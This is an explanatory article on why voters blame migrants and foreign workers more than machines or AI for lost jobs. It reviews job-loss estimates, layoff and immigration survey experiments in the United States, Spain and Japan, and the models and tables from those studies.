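# Why Voters React Differently to Labor Competition from Migrants and from Machines

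## What is the puzzle, and how do researchers study it?

Labor competition is pressure on a worker's job or wage from someone or something that can do the same work more cheaply. It has three main sources. Migrants take jobs in the country where they settle. Foreign workers compete from abroad, either because people import the goods they make or because a company moves its production to them, which economists call offshoring. Machines and software take over tasks that people did, which is called automation. Artificial intelligence (AI) is its newest form.

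Voters react differently to competition for jobs from migrants and from machines. Parties in the United States and Europe have won votes by promising tariffs and tighter borders, while for decades few politicians promised to limit automation. Economists and political scientists have used surveys, experiments and election results to try to find out why.

### The same loss from three directions

In an invented example, a town's plant employs 100 people at $40,000 a year each. The owner can replace 40 of them for $25,000 a year each by hiring migrants who accept that wage, buying from a plant abroad that charges that much per job with shipping included, or using machines whose lease, power and upkeep add up to the same amount. The 40 replaced workers each lose $40,000 a year, or $12,000 a year if they later find work that pays $28,000. These losses are the same whichever substitute the owner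 chooses. The other 60 workers are also in the same position in all three cases, because anyone who asks for a raise knows that a replacement costs $25,000.

The cases do differ in where the rest of the money goes. The owner now pays $1 million a year for the work the forty used to do. If migrants do it, they receive the money as wages and rent homes, buy groceries and pay taxes in the town, though they also use its schools and clinics. If the work moves abroad, foreign workers spend the money in their own country, and only part of it returns as orders for exports. If machines do the work, the money goes to the manufacturer, its shareholders and its technicians, who may live elsewhere. By this measure, the town as a whole loses least when migrants do the work. But migrants, unlike workers abroad, can also apply for the $28,000 jobs on which the forty now depend.

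The owner saves $600,000 a year in every case. If the plant has strong rivals, most of that saving will reach customers. At 100,000 units a year, the price could fall by $6, and the plant might then sell enough extra units to rehire some of the forty workers. If the plant has no rivals, the owner keeps the money. So whether prices fall depends more on competition among sellers than on who or what does the work.

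### How many jobs each has cost

Economists have studied Chinese imports most closely. After China joined the World Trade Organization in 2001, its exports to the United States surged, which economists call the China shock. Acemoglu, Autor and colleagues (2014), in *Import Competition and the Great U.S. Employment Sag of the 2000s*, estimate a net loss of 2.0 to 2.4 million American jobs between 1999 and 2011, including knock-on effects in other industries. That is a modest share of the whole decline in American manufacturing. Di Tella and Rodrik (2020), in *Labour Market Shocks and the Demand for Trade Protection*, cite the published version of the same study for the estimate that Chinese imports caused 10 percent of the factory job losses in the 2000s, or nearly 20 percent with indirect effects.

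Other estimates differ widely from this one. Rogelberg (2026), in *Fortune*, attributes 59.3 percent of US manufacturing job losses between 2001 and 2019 to China. In 2025 the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, spoke of 3.7 million lost jobs. Civitas Outlook's *Did ‘China Shock’ Throw Millions of Americans Out of Work?* (2025) called that number at least two to four times too high and suggested that trade with China may have raised manufacturing employment.

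Much of the gap comes from differences in method. The best-known studies compare local areas that faced heavy Chinese competition with areas that faced little. *You Autor Know*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, notes that when largely the same researchers defined import competition somewhat differently, the estimated effect grew nearly threefold. Comparing places also can't give a national total by itself, because jobs may have grown elsewhere. The Archbridge Institute's *The Real Story of the China Shock* argues that they mostly did. The local damage is much less in doubt. Archbridge acknowledges it, and MIT Sloan's *What is China shock?* describes low wages and high unemployment lasting at least a decade in the hardest-hit places.

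Offshoring in the narrow sense seems to account for a small share of layoffs. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics attributed about 3 percent of them to employers moving work to another place.

The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo estimated in 2020 that each additional industrial robot eliminated about 5.6 jobs, and that one more robot per thousand workers lowered wages by about half a percent. They also compared local areas, so the doubt about national totals applies to their work too. Robots are only one kind of automation. American factories nearly doubled their output between 1987 and 2018 with about 30 percent fewer workers, which is the main reason many economists think technology caused more of the decline in factory jobs than trade did. Part of that inference attributes to technology the losses that trade does not explain. But if Chinese imports explain 10 or 20 percent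 of the losses, machines do not necessarily explain the rest, because Americans also changed what they bought.

The evidence of harm to workers is weakest for immigration. In 1980 a sudden wave of Cuban migrants reached Miami, and the economist David Card later found virtually no effect on the wages or unemployment of the city's low-skilled workers. George Borjas re-examined the episode and found a steep fall in wages among men who had not finished high school, and economists still argue over which workers to count. Giovanni Peri and Chad Sparber found that when migrants take manual jobs, native workers tend to move into jobs that need more communication. This research is mostly about wages, and there is no accepted estimate of jobs lost to migrants comparable to the one for Chinese imports.

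The estimates for AI are the newest and the least settled. US unemployment was 4 percent in November 2026, according to Scripps News' *US hiring unexpectedly stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026), so there is no mass unemployment. The clearest sign of harm is among young workers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) used payroll records of 3.5 to 5 million workers a month and found no economy-wide job loss. But employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with employment of their less exposed peers. The gap came mainly from firms hiring fewer young workers, and much less from more of them leaving or losing their jobs. The paper presents this as description rather than proof of cause. Some of the divergence began before ChatGPT, and it shrinks after accounting for education.

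Other studies find smaller effects. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no jump in graduates' unemployment in the summer of 2026. The Budget Lab at Yale found no link between AI use and employment in October, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026). In a Census Bureau survey summarized by Tabarrok (2026) in *AI and Employment*, 2.3 percent of firms said AI had increased their employment over the previous six months, 2.0 percent said it had reduced it, and the rest saw no change. Studies of this kind usually combine employment records with a score for how exposed each occupation is to AI, as Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* describes, and both the records and the scores vary from study to study. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators June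 2026 Update* (2026) also cites research that attributes the drop in junior hiring to remote work rather than AI.

Another count uses the reasons employers give for job cuts. US employers announced 692,510 cuts from January through November 2026, according to Blumenfeld (2026) in *Challenger Report*, the monthly tally of the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas. They blamed AI for 142,393 of them, or 21 percent, according to CFi.CN's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026), which draws on the same tally. Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026) puts the share for November alone at 28 percent. There is some reason to doubt these numbers, since a company may prefer to blame AI publicly rather than weak sales. A policy brief from SIEPR, Stanford's economic policy institute, notes that industry leaders and labor economists are skeptical of them. The count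 also misses people whom firms never hired. American white-collar employment is 1.5 million below its pre-pandemic trend, according to a calculation reported by Irwin and Brown (2026) in *1m+ missing jobs*, though high interest rates and the end of a pandemic hiring spree may explain part of that.

The investment bank Goldman Sachs estimates that AI has eliminated a net 16,000 US jobs per month, not counting hiring to build data centers, according to BeInCrypto's *Goldman Sachs Says AI Cost US Economy 16,000 Jobs Per Month*. The China shock eliminated 2.0 to 2.4 million jobs over twelve years, or roughly 14,000 to 17,000 a month. If Goldman is about right, AI is already eliminating jobs about as fast as the trade shock that reshaped American politics. In October 2026 the bank's economist Joseph Briggs forecast that AI could displace up to 9 percent of workers, with most of the losses likely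 to come in recessions (Lichtenberg 2026, *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*).

### The mismatch

Public anger does not match these figures. Migrants and foreign workers attract most of it, though the evidence of harm is weakest for migrants. Automation has probably harmed factory workers more than either, but it has attracted little anger. In 2016 a large US election survey asked people to name the country's most important problem, and only three of the 3,650 answers mentioned automation or technology.

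The size of the mismatch depends on disputed numbers. If China caused 59 percent of factory job losses, then voters who blame trade are mostly right about the factories, and only the hostility to migrants remains puzzling. But part of the puzzle doesn't depend on job counts. Suppose two people lose the same job at the same wage, one to a factory abroad and one to a machine. Would the public want the government to do the same for both? Di Tella and Rodrik give three reasons why it might not. Voters may exaggerate the damage trade does, be swayed by politicians who target foreigners, or regard a loss to trade as a different kind of wrong, whatever its size.

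### Blocking and compensating

Governments can respond to labor competition in two broad ways. They can block it with tariffs, immigration limits or restrictions on machines, such as a rule that every truck must have a human driver. Or they can let the change happen and compensate the people who lose from it, through unemployment benefits, cash transfers or retraining.

Economists usually prefer compensating workers to imposing tariffs. Di Tella and Rodrik explain in *The protectionist instinct* that a tariff taxes a narrow range of goods and encourages inefficient production at home. In the invented town, a 60 percent tariff would raise the cost of the foreign plant from $25,000 to $40,000 a job and save all 40 jobs, but owners and customers would give up the $600,000 saving every year. Paying each of the 40 workers the $12,000 they lose would cost $480,000, leaving $120,000 of the gain.

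This arithmetic is incomplete. Taxpayers have to fund the transfer, and a later government may cancel it. Many people also want work, not only income. Irwin and Brown report that Gene Sperling, who advised three Democratic presidents, argued in 2026 that full employment should come before cash payments to people who lose work to AI. Sperling would use part of the gains from AI to create jobs in caregiving, education and public services, which is neither blocking nor compensation in the usual sense. Employers also have a stake, because a tariff protects the owner of a struggling plant as well as its workers, while a benefit check goes only to the workers.

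### How the experiments work

Plants that move abroad differ from plants that automate in their industry, their region and the politics of their workers, so it is hard to isolate how the cause of a job loss affects people's reactions. Three survey designs get around this by randomly varying part of what people read.

In a vignette experiment, researchers randomly assign people to read versions of a short story that differ in one detail. Di Tella and Rodrik, for example, showed more than 6,000 Americans a mock news article about a closing garment plant and varied the reason for the closure. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average, so differences in their answers can be attributed to the detail that changed.

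In a conjoint experiment, people choose between options with several features that vary at random. They might compare two plans for a shrinking industry that differ in what they block, what laid-off workers receive and what taxpayers pay. Suppose people choose plans that restrict imports in 58 percent of the pairings where they appear, and plans that restrict machines in 46 percent. The 12-point gap is the effect of restricting imports rather than machines, averaged over all the other features. Respondents have to weigh costs, which a plain question rarely requires, and someone who dislikes migrants can act on it without admitting it. But the average can mislead, because a minority with strong feelings can outweigh a majority that leans mildly the other way.

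An information experiment gives a random group some facts before asking the survey questions. It is the natural test for misplaced blame, or holding migrants or foreign workers responsible for job losses that machines caused. A researcher could tell half the sample that Chinese imports account for about 10 percent of lost factory jobs and then ask everyone about tariffs. If support is lower among those who read the figure, some of it rested on a mistaken belief. If it is not lower, the result is harder to interpret, because people may distrust the figure or want tariffs for reasons unrelated to job counts. Estimates of the share run from 10 to 59 percent, so the result may also depend on which figure the researcher chooses.

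All three designs record stated preferences, meaning what people say when their answers have no consequences for them. They are good at showing whether a cause matters and in which direction, but much weaker at showing how much it affects votes, since a voter may care more about prices or abortion. Antoniades, Balcazar and colleagues (2025) warn in *The Electoral Consequences of AI Adoption* that many studies prompt people to imagine losing their job to AI, and that this framing can heavily shape the replies. They cite Andrew Yang, whose 2020 presidential campaign centered on technological unemployment and failed to catch on. One losing candidate is weak evidence, but the warning is fair. Di Tella and Rodrik paid respondents a dollar each through Amazon's online task market, and their sample was younger and better educated than Americans in general. The comparison between groups is still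 valid, though the size of the effects may differ in the wider population.

For these reasons, researchers also compare election results in places that imports, robots or AI affected to different degrees. These results show how people actually voted but not why, and a voter who has lost work to a robot can choose only among the programs that parties offer.

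## Does the cause of a layoff change what people want done about it?

The cause of a layoff mainly affects whether people want the government to stop it. People support about the same help for laid-off workers whether the jobs went to machines or to foreign workers, but they are more likely to want the government to stop the layoffs when foreign workers get the jobs. Most of the evidence comes from two 2018 surveys, one American and one Spanish, which give different estimates of how large this difference is.

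### One plant, six reasons to close

Di Tella and Rodrik ran their survey in June and July 2018. Each respondent read a short newspaper article about a garment plant in a town called Creekstown. In six versions of the article, 900 jobs were at risk, and a company spokesman explained why. Five versions each gave a different reason: investment in automation and other new technology, falling demand for the plant's products, mistakes by its managers, outsourcing to France, or outsourcing to Cambodia. The sixth also named Cambodia and added that child labor and unsafe working conditions can be common in developing countries. All six ended with a longtime employee predicting that many workers would become unemployed and the rest would have to accept lower pay. A control group read about the plant's plans for the year, with no closure or job losses.

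Respondents then chose whether the federal government should do nothing, give the laid-off workers financial assistance (such as unemployment pay or training), or restrict garment imports with measures such as tariffs. They could pick only one. After the researchers removed the fastest tenth of respondents and 37 people who admitted to not paying attention, 5,685 remained, or about 800 for each version.

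| Cause in the article | Do nothing | Help the workers | Limit imports |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (control group, no job losses) | 21 | 68 | 10 |
| New technology | 12 | 72 | 16 |
| Falling demand | 13 | 70 | 17 |
| Bad management | 14 | 74 | 12 |
| Outsourcing to France | 12 | 64 | 25 |
| Outsourcing to Cambodia | 8 | 61 | 31 |
| Cambodia, with labor abuses | 9 | 61 | 30 |

*Percentage of respondents choosing each response in Di Tella and Rodrik. Rounding keeps some rows from adding up to 100.*

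In every version of the story, most people wanted to help the workers. Even among those who read about outsourcing to Cambodia, twice as many chose help as chose import limits. But the cause of the layoffs changed support for import limits much more than support for help. Outsourcing to Cambodia tripled support for import limits, while new technology raised it by 6 points, about as much as a fall in demand for the company's products did. Respondents seem to have seen new technology as an ordinary business misfortune.

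The wording does not explain the gap between technology and trade, because the technology article and the outsourcing articles all included a line about how such changes lower costs and raise productivity.

The France and Cambodia versions of the article differed only in the country's name, yet responses differed by 6 points. In a column for RIETI, a Japanese research institute, Di Tella and Rodrik argued that chauvinism is unlikely to explain this, since a chauvinist should mind losing to a rich rival more than losing to a poor country. That is not obviously right, because a chauvinist may also look down on Cambodians more than on the French. Readers may also have assumed that Cambodian factories compete by mistreating workers, which would explain why adding a sentence about labor abuses made no difference on average.

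Bad management was the only cause that clearly raised support for helping workers, but demand for import limits stayed about the same as in the control group. Di Tella and Rodrik suggest that people did not want to reward the managers, since a tariff protects the company as well as its employees. The bad-management article also included the line about investing in automation, so its readers learned about the same machines and also that managers had failed. Adding someone to blame inside the company cut the demand for import limits from 16 to 12 percent.

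### The persuasion rate

A 6-point rise means more when few people are left to convince. To allow for this, Di Tella and Rodrik use a measure called the persuasion rate, the share of people who change their answer among those who did not already hold the view. The economists Stefano DellaVigna and Matthew Gentzkow write it as

f = 100 × (y_T − y_C) / (e_T − e_C) × 1 / (1 − y_0)

where y_T and y_C are the shares of the treatment and control groups that choose the response, e_T and e_C are the shares of each group that received the message, and y_0 is the share that would choose the response without any message. In a study of television advertising, the middle term matters a great deal, because many people in the target area never see the advertisement. In this survey everyone in the treatment group read the article and nobody in the control group did, so e_T − e_C equals 1. The control group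 also shows what people choose without the message, so y_0 equals y_C. The formula shrinks to

f = 100 × (y_T − y_C) / (1 − y_C)

When the layoffs were attributed to technology, the share of people who wanted import limits rose from 10 to 16 percent. Since 90 percent did not already want limits, the 6-point rise means that about 7 percent of them were persuaded. The same calculation gives 23 percent for trade with Cambodia, where the rise was 21 points, 16 percent for trade with France, and about 1 percent for bad management. The average across the three trade versions was 20 percent, near the top of the range that DellaVigna and Gentzkow found across many studies of consumer and political marketing.

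The technology story raised support for help to workers by only 3 or 4 points, but just 32 percent of people didn't already support it, so the persuasion rate was 10 percent. That is slightly higher than the story's persuasion rate for import limits. The evidence that support for help rose is weak, though, because the increase was only borderline statistically significant.

The rate works badly when support falls. Di Tella and Rodrik report −23 percent for the effect of the Cambodia story on support for help, which is a 7-point drop divided by the 32 percent who already did not want help. It makes more sense to divide by the 68 percent who wanted help and could have changed their minds, which gives about 10 percent. The rate also measures only net change, so readers who moved toward import limits cancel out those who moved away.

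### Trump and Clinton supporters

Respondents also said where they had stood in the 2016 presidential election. Among firm Clinton supporters, 8 percent of those given the technology story wanted import limits, compared with 7 percent in the control group. Among firm Trump supporters, the technology story raised the share from 17 to 25 percent. The Cambodia story raised it to 16 percent among Clinton supporters and 56 percent among Trump supporters. People who leaned toward one candidate without firmly supporting either fell in between.

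Di Tella and Rodrik stress that Clinton supporters who read about outsourcing wanted import limits about as often as Trump supporters who had read about no job losses. They conclude that campaigns can easily manipulate views on trade. The comparison is correct, but more than four in five people in each group chose something else. The survey also recorded answers within minutes of the story, and the researchers leave open whether the effect lasts.

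Mentioning labor abuses in the article seemed to raise support for import limits among firm Clinton supporters, from 16 to 19 percent, and lower it among firm Trump supporters, from 56 to 50 percent. The difference between the two responses is of borderline statistical significance at best, and Di Tella and Rodrik call the Trump supporters' reaction puzzling.

The trade stories raised the demand for import limits by about 20 points among people both with and without a college degree. Among people with a postgraduate degree, the rise was only 8 points, which could be due to chance.

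### What the American survey could not show

The sample was much younger and better educated than the American sample of the World Values Survey, an international opinion survey. The average respondent was 37, against 46, and only 33 percent had no college degree, against 64 percent. People with postgraduate degrees, who reacted least to trade stories, were overrepresented. Clinton supporters and leaners outnumbered Trump's by 62 to 38. If the two camps had been equal, about 17 percent of respondents would have wanted import limits after the technology story and 34 percent after the Cambodia story, instead of 16 and 31. So the sample probably made the gap between the two stories look slightly smaller than it is.

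A more serious problem is that the list of answers included a limit on imports but no limit on machines. Someone who read the technology story and wanted the government to stop the company from automating could choose only help, doing nothing, or a tariff on foreign clothes, which would not limit the machines but might keep a struggling plant in business. The 16 percent is therefore a poor measure of how many people would block automation.

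Because people could choose only one answer, the results may understate support for helping workers. That support fell from 68 to 61 percent after the Cambodia story. It would be strange if people cared less about workers who lost their jobs to Cambodia. More likely, some people wanted both help and import limits and chose import limits. Most of the increase in support for import limits came from the share who wanted the government to do nothing, which fell by 13 points.

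### New workers or robots in Spain

A Spanish study, *Automation versus openness*, avoids both problems. In November and December 2018, it surveyed 3,100 working-age people who were employed or looking for work, with quotas for gender, age and education. (The main regressions list about 3,700 responses.) Each respondent read one of six versions of a hypothetical scenario in which a company in Spain dismisses almost all its workers and moves production to a new site. The site was in another region of Spain, in Portugal or in China, and either newly hired workers or robots did all the work there.

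Respondents then rated each of three government measures from strongly against to strongly in favor: compensating the dismissed workers, offering them training, and preventing the company from making the change. The question included a reminder that all three have economic costs.

About 79 percent favored training, the most popular measure, and about 57 percent favored compensation. Neither figure changed noticeably whether a robot in China or another Spaniard replaced the worker. This supports the suspicion that the drop in the American survey occurred because people had to choose one answer.

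Stopping the company was the least popular measure overall, at 51 percent, and the only one to which the cause made a difference.

| New site | New workers take over | Robots take over |
|---|---|---|
| Another region of Spain | 48 | about 46 |
| Portugal | 55 | about 54 |
| China | 57 | about 48 |

*Percentage in favor of preventing the company from making the change, in *Automation versus openness*. The figures for robots are conversions of the study's regression estimates into shares.*

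Support for stopping the company was 7 points higher when Portuguese workers took over the jobs, and 9 points higher when Chinese workers did, than when Spanish workers did. The share strongly in favor was 4 to 5 points higher. The researchers conclude that replacement by foreign workers provokes demand for blocking the change, while replacement by robots does not.

The second half of that conclusion is less secure than the first. Robots in Portugal raised support almost as much as Portuguese workers did. That rise is statistically significant in the simplest analysis but not after adjusting for age, income, occupation and other traits, and the researchers don't rely on it. Without it, the case that people mind robots less than foreign workers rests mainly on China, where the gap is about 9 points. In Portugal the gap is close to zero. Each version had only about 500 or 600 readers, so a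 gap of a few points in either direction could be chance. The study also finds little of the difference between rich and poor countries that appeared in the American results, since demand for blocking was nearly the same for Portugal and China when people did the work.

Nearly half of Spanish respondents would have the government stop a company from replacing its staff with robots at another Spanish site. In the American survey, 16 percent chose import limits after a story about automation. The two countries differ, and people who can approve of several measures will approve of more of them. Still, much of the apparent indifference to machines in the American study probably arises because respondents had no option to block them. The gap between foreign workers and robots is also smaller in Spain, where demand for blocking rose by less than a fifth between Chinese robots and Chinese workers.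 In the American survey, it nearly doubled between the technology story and the Cambodia story.

The Spanish design has its own weakness, because the company moves in every version. Nobody read about robots being installed at the existing plant, which is how most people would picture automation. A respondent who wanted to prevent "this change" may have meant the robots, the dismissals or the move. In the versions with robots abroad, respondents may have wanted to stop the company as much because it was moving the factory to Portugal as because it was using robots there.

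The researchers scored each respondent's occupation by how routine its tasks are, a common indicator of automation risk. The score did not predict support for any of the three measures, and people in routine jobs did not react more strongly to the robot stories. This suggests that respondents judged the case on its merits and did not simply imagine themselves in it.

In both surveys, the foreign workers in the stories were all abroad, in France, Cambodia, Portugal or China, so the results can't show how people would react if the company had stayed in the country and hired migrants.

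### Who deserves a basic income?

The Spanish researchers also asked whether people consider workers who lose out to machines more deserving of money than workers who lose out to trade. People who resent the foreigners who gained from trade might sympathize more with the workers who lost out to it. But people who think machines make a worker's skills worthless for good might want to give more to workers who lose out to machines.

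In a conjoint experiment, each respondent saw descriptions of two unemployed people and chose which should have priority for a guaranteed income, which the survey described as a monthly benefit for people on low incomes with no time limit. The descriptions varied at random in gender, age, education, former pay and the reason for losing the last job. The seven possible reasons were illness, low productivity, robots and software making the job redundant, production moving to China, production moving to Portugal, the company being unable to compete with foreign products, and the company closing because of bad management.

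Respondents were most generous to people who had been ill and least generous to those with low productivity. People who had lost their jobs to technology were 20 percentage points more likely to be chosen than those with low productivity, an advantage as large as that of middle-aged workers over young ones.

Workers who had lost out to China, Portugal, foreign products or their own managers had about the same advantage, and the researchers could not distinguish any of these causes from technology. They also asked how hard it would be for each person to find another job, how often that person would be unemployed again, and how much sympathy the respondent felt. The answers to all three questions were similar for technology and trade. The results suggest that respondents cared whether the worker was at fault, and that when the worker was not, they did not care who or what had taken the job.

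However, respondents had to pick one of the two, even if they opposed any guaranteed income. Their answers show who they thought should come first, but not whether they wanted the program or how generous they thought it should be.

### Separating the cause from the loss

The two studies also differ in what they compared the machine story with. The American control group read about no job losses, so the rise from 10 to 16 percent combines the effect of learning that 900 people may lose their jobs with the effect of learning that machines are the reason. The similar result for falling demand suggests that most of the rise came from learning about the possible job losses.

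Ladreit (2022), in *Automation and Public Policy Preferences*, designed an experiment to isolate the second effect. The sample was 2,977 Americans, with quotas to match the population by gender, age, race, income, education and region. Everyone read a newspaper-style article about a food manufacturer laying off a fifth of its workforce. One group's article gave no reason for the layoffs, and another's attributed them to the company's plan to automate part of its production. A third group read the automation article after learning how well the US government ranks internationally for effectiveness.

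Respondents then rated six policies: retraining, financial assistance, higher taxes on firms, regulation of how firms operate, tariffs, and limits on immigration. Among those who had read no reason for the layoffs, about three quarters supported retraining and financial assistance, and every other policy had more supporters than opponents. Reading that machines were the cause made almost no difference. Ladreit grouped the policies into three indices, and the effect on each was at most 0.03 standard deviations, where a standard deviation measures how widely people's answers usually spread. The study was large enough to detect an effect of 0.13, which would still be small. The only sign of a change was a slight, barely statistically significant increase in the share who thought the government should be responsible for helping the workers.

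So the modest reaction to machines in the American garment study was probably a reaction to the layoffs themselves. But people who read about layoffs with no stated cause may have supplied one. If many of them assumed automation, both groups were thinking about the same thing, and the experiment was a weak test of whether the cause matters.

Ladreit's list also lacked a direct limit on machines; the closest item was regulation of firms. Ladreit summarizes a 2022 experiment by Wu that did include one. Reading a story about automation increased people's demand to restrict companies' use of new technology, but on average didn't change their support for limits on trade and immigration. However, Wu's control group, like Di Tella and Rodrik's, didn't read about any layoffs, so the increase could reflect the layoffs themselves as well as their cause. Consistent with Wu's result, *The source of economic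 shocks matters for their political outcomes* (Baccini, Ciobanu and Pelc, 2025) found that Americans see more of a role for politicians in preventing layoffs from automation or offshoring than layoffs from ordinary bankruptcies.

A British experiment by Karen Jeffrey suggests that presentation also matters. She gave people statements about inequality and the harm automation does to workers, which raised their support for compensation, including unemployment benefits and a basic income. News of one company's layoff and the reason for it may be too weak to have that effect.

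### A different answer in Japan

People do not always demand trade barriers after a trade loss. Naoi's *Do Trade-Originated Income Shocks Mobilize Higher Backlash Against Free Trade* reports parallel experiments with 2,000 Americans and 3,798 Japanese around the 2012 elections in both countries. The experiments came six years before the garment study and had no version about machines. Respondents read about manufacturing or farm workers who had lost income because of a trade agreement, a natural disaster, or an unstated cause. Naoi then measured support for compensating the workers and for the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement then under negotiation.

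The Americans responded much as they had in 2018. Reading that trade had caused the job loss lowered their support for the agreement by 5 to 10 points and did not raise their support for compensation. In Japan, the same information did not lower support for the agreement, but it raised support for compensating manufacturing workers by about 5 points.

Support for compensating farmers, however, dropped by about 5 points in Japan when trade was the cause, and Naoi reports a backlash of 5 to 10 points across the two countries. Naoi attributes this to resentment of groups that already receive a lot of help. Japanese consumers bear 91 percent of the cost of supporting farmers, mainly through high food prices, while American consumers bear 37 percent and taxpayers the rest. The reaction was strongest among the Japanese most affected by food prices. In households earning under four million yen (about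 $40,000) a year, citing trade as the cause lowered support for compensating farmers by 18 points.

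## Do people oppose migrants because they compete for jobs?

Fear for one's own job explains little of the public's opposition to migrants. It matters to some workers, such as programmers, but they are too few to shape national opinion. The 2018 layoff experiments can't answer the question because the foreign workers in those stories stayed abroad, but researchers have also studied attitudes to immigration directly.

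### Who should object to whom

In the simple model behind the labor-competition account, workers' pay depends on how scarce their skills are. If many cleaners arrive from abroad, cleaners' wages fall and engineers' wages rise, because there is now more low-skilled labor for each engineer to work with. If many engineers arrive instead, engineers' wages fall and cleaners' wages rise. People who know this and care about their own pay should therefore oppose migrants whose skills match their own and welcome the others.

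Early surveys seemed to support the idea that people oppose migrants because they compete for jobs. In *Labor Market Competition And Individual Preferences Over Immigration Policy*, Scheve and Slaughter (2001) used three years of American survey data and found that less-skilled workers, as measured by years of education, were more likely to want limits on immigration. They inferred that these workers feared competition from low-skilled migrants. The economist Anna Maria Mayda found a similar link in international surveys from the mid-1990s, where skilled people supported immigration most in countries whose natives were more skilled than the migrants.

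Scheve and Slaughter also found that the link between skill and opposition to immigration was no stronger in places with many immigrants, where competition should be easiest to see. Job competition can explain this only if migrants lower wages across the whole country, not just where they settle.

A bigger problem was that the surveys asked about immigration in general, so researchers had to assume that respondents were thinking of low-skilled migrants. Educated people also tend to be more tolerant, to like cultural diversity more and to know more economics, and any of these could make them favor immigration. A proper test has to ask workers about migrants who would compete with them for jobs, for example, engineers about migrant engineers.

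### Asking about each kind of migrant

In *Attitudes toward Highly Skilled and Low-skilled Immigration*, Hainmueller and Hiscox (2010) surveyed 1,601 Americans in the winter of 2007–08. They asked a random half whether the United States should allow more highly skilled immigrants, and the other half whether it should allow more low-skilled immigrants. More than 60 percent opposed admitting more low-skilled immigrants, compared with 40 percent for highly skilled immigrants. In a pilot, opposition to "immigrants" with no skill level mentioned was between the two, so researchers who used earlier surveys were probably wrong to assume that everyone pictured low-skilled migrants.

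College graduates and people who had not finished high school both preferred highly skilled migrants to low-skilled ones. If job competition explained opposition to migrants, college graduates would have preferred low-skilled migrants. Support for both kinds of migrant rose with education, and the pattern was similar among people outside the labor force, who had no job to lose. Two weeks later the researchers asked some of the same people the other version of the question and got the same result.

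Europeans had already given similar answers in a 2003 survey of 22 countries, which Hainmueller and Hiscox analyzed in *Educated Preferences*. In all 22, more educated people were more favorable to migrants from both richer and poorer countries.

Education is a crude measure of the work someone does, however. Hainmueller, Hiscox and Margalit (2015), in *Do concerns about labor market competition shape attitudes toward immigration?*, therefore surveyed about 4,000 native-born American workers in 12 industries, from food processing to finance. Each worker answered questions about four kinds of immigrant, who were either highly skilled or low-skilled and either familiar or unfamiliar with American values and traditions. The researchers modeled the answers as

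support = α + δE + θH + γ(E × H) + controls

where E is the worker's education, from 1 (high school or less) to 4 (a graduate degree), and H is 1 for highly skilled immigrants and 0 for low-skilled ones. Support is an index, which the model converts into the probability that a worker wants more immigrants of that kind. A worker's preference for highly skilled over low-skilled immigrants is therefore θ + γE.

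If workers oppose immigrants who compete with them for jobs, the preference for highly skilled immigrants should be positive among the least educated workers and negative among the most educated, so γ must be negative and fairly large in magnitude. The estimates were 0.237 for θ and 0.078 for γ, which put the preference at about 0.32 among the least educated workers and 0.55 among the most educated.

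| Respondents | More low-skilled immigrants | More highly skilled immigrants |
|---|---|---|
| Hainmueller and Hiscox: did not finish high school | 7 | 29 |
| Hainmueller and Hiscox: bachelor's degree or higher | 31 | over 50 |
| Hainmueller and colleagues: high school or less | 9 | 16 |
| Hainmueller and colleagues: graduate degree | 32 | 53 |

*Percentage in favor of admitting more immigrants of each kind. The figures in the last two rows are model estimates for an otherwise typical worker.*

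In the industry survey, support for highly skilled immigrants exceeded support for low-skilled immigrants by 7 points among less educated respondents and by 21 points among more educated ones. The ratio was nearly the same in both groups, at 1.7 or 1.8. The competition account predicts that more educated respondents would prefer low-skilled immigrants, and neither measure shows this.

Respondents' industry made little difference either. Moving from some college to a graduate degree raised support for low-skilled immigration by 17 points in industries that produce little per worker and by 14 points in those that produce a lot, a difference that could be due to chance. Results were also similar in industries that depend heavily on foreign workers and those that don't. The researchers then offered to email respondents' views to their member of Congress, and respondents' willingness to have them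 sent followed the same pattern as the survey answers.

These tests reject the combination of assumptions that migrants lower the wages of similar workers, that workers know this, and that they judge immigration accordingly. Some economic models that include trade predict that immigration barely changes wages, because the country makes more of the goods that migrants help to produce and imports less of them. If these models are right, an engineer who welcomes foreign engineers may care a great deal about pay but see no threat to it.

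### Where competition does matter

Technology workers do object to migrants who compete directly with them for jobs. *Are American Workers Economically Threatened by Immigrants?* (Malhotra, Margalit and Mo 2014) summarizes a national survey about H-1B visas, which let American companies hire skilled foreigners. About half of recent visa holders worked in computing, and 52 percent were born in India. The survey included extra interviews in counties with many technology workers. Technology workers were 11 percentage points more likely than similar people in other industries to want fewer H-1B visas.

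Dislike of foreigners does not seem to explain the difference. The difference was still 10 points among technology workers who felt no cultural threat, and it was larger among those who felt insecure in their jobs. Technology workers were also no more opposed than others to Indian immigration in general.

Yotam Margalit worked on both this study and the industry survey, and their findings are compatible. The industry survey asked about "highly skilled" immigrants, a group that includes doctors and scientists, while the visa question was about people who might apply for the respondent's own job. Malhotra and colleagues also distinguish between how common a threat is and how strongly it affects those who feel it. If technology workers made up 5 percent of the workforce, an 11-point shift among them would change the national result by about half a point, which most surveys would miss. Cultural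 worries are easier to detect because they can affect anyone.

Sergi Pardos-Prado and Carla Xena found that workers whose skills are hard to use elsewhere feel less secure when migrants compete for similar jobs, and that this raises hostility to immigration at every level of education, according to a summary by Poliscidata. The industry survey found little sign of this. Attitudes followed much the same pattern whether or not workers said they could easily find an equally good job in another industry. But that comparison used industry averages, which can hide a threatened minority.

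### Concern for the country as a whole

The main alternative explanation is that people judge migrants by their expected effects on the country's economy and culture. Political scientists call such judgments sociotropic. If these judgments drive people's attitudes, engineers and cleaners should favor the same migrants, as they did in the surveys above.

Hainmueller and Hopkins, in *The Hidden American Immigration Consensus*, tested the two accounts in a conjoint experiment with 1,407 American citizens in the winter of 2011–12. Each respondent saw five pairs of applicants for admission to the United States and chose one from each pair. The experiment randomly varied nine attributes of the applicants, including education, profession, English skills and country of origin.

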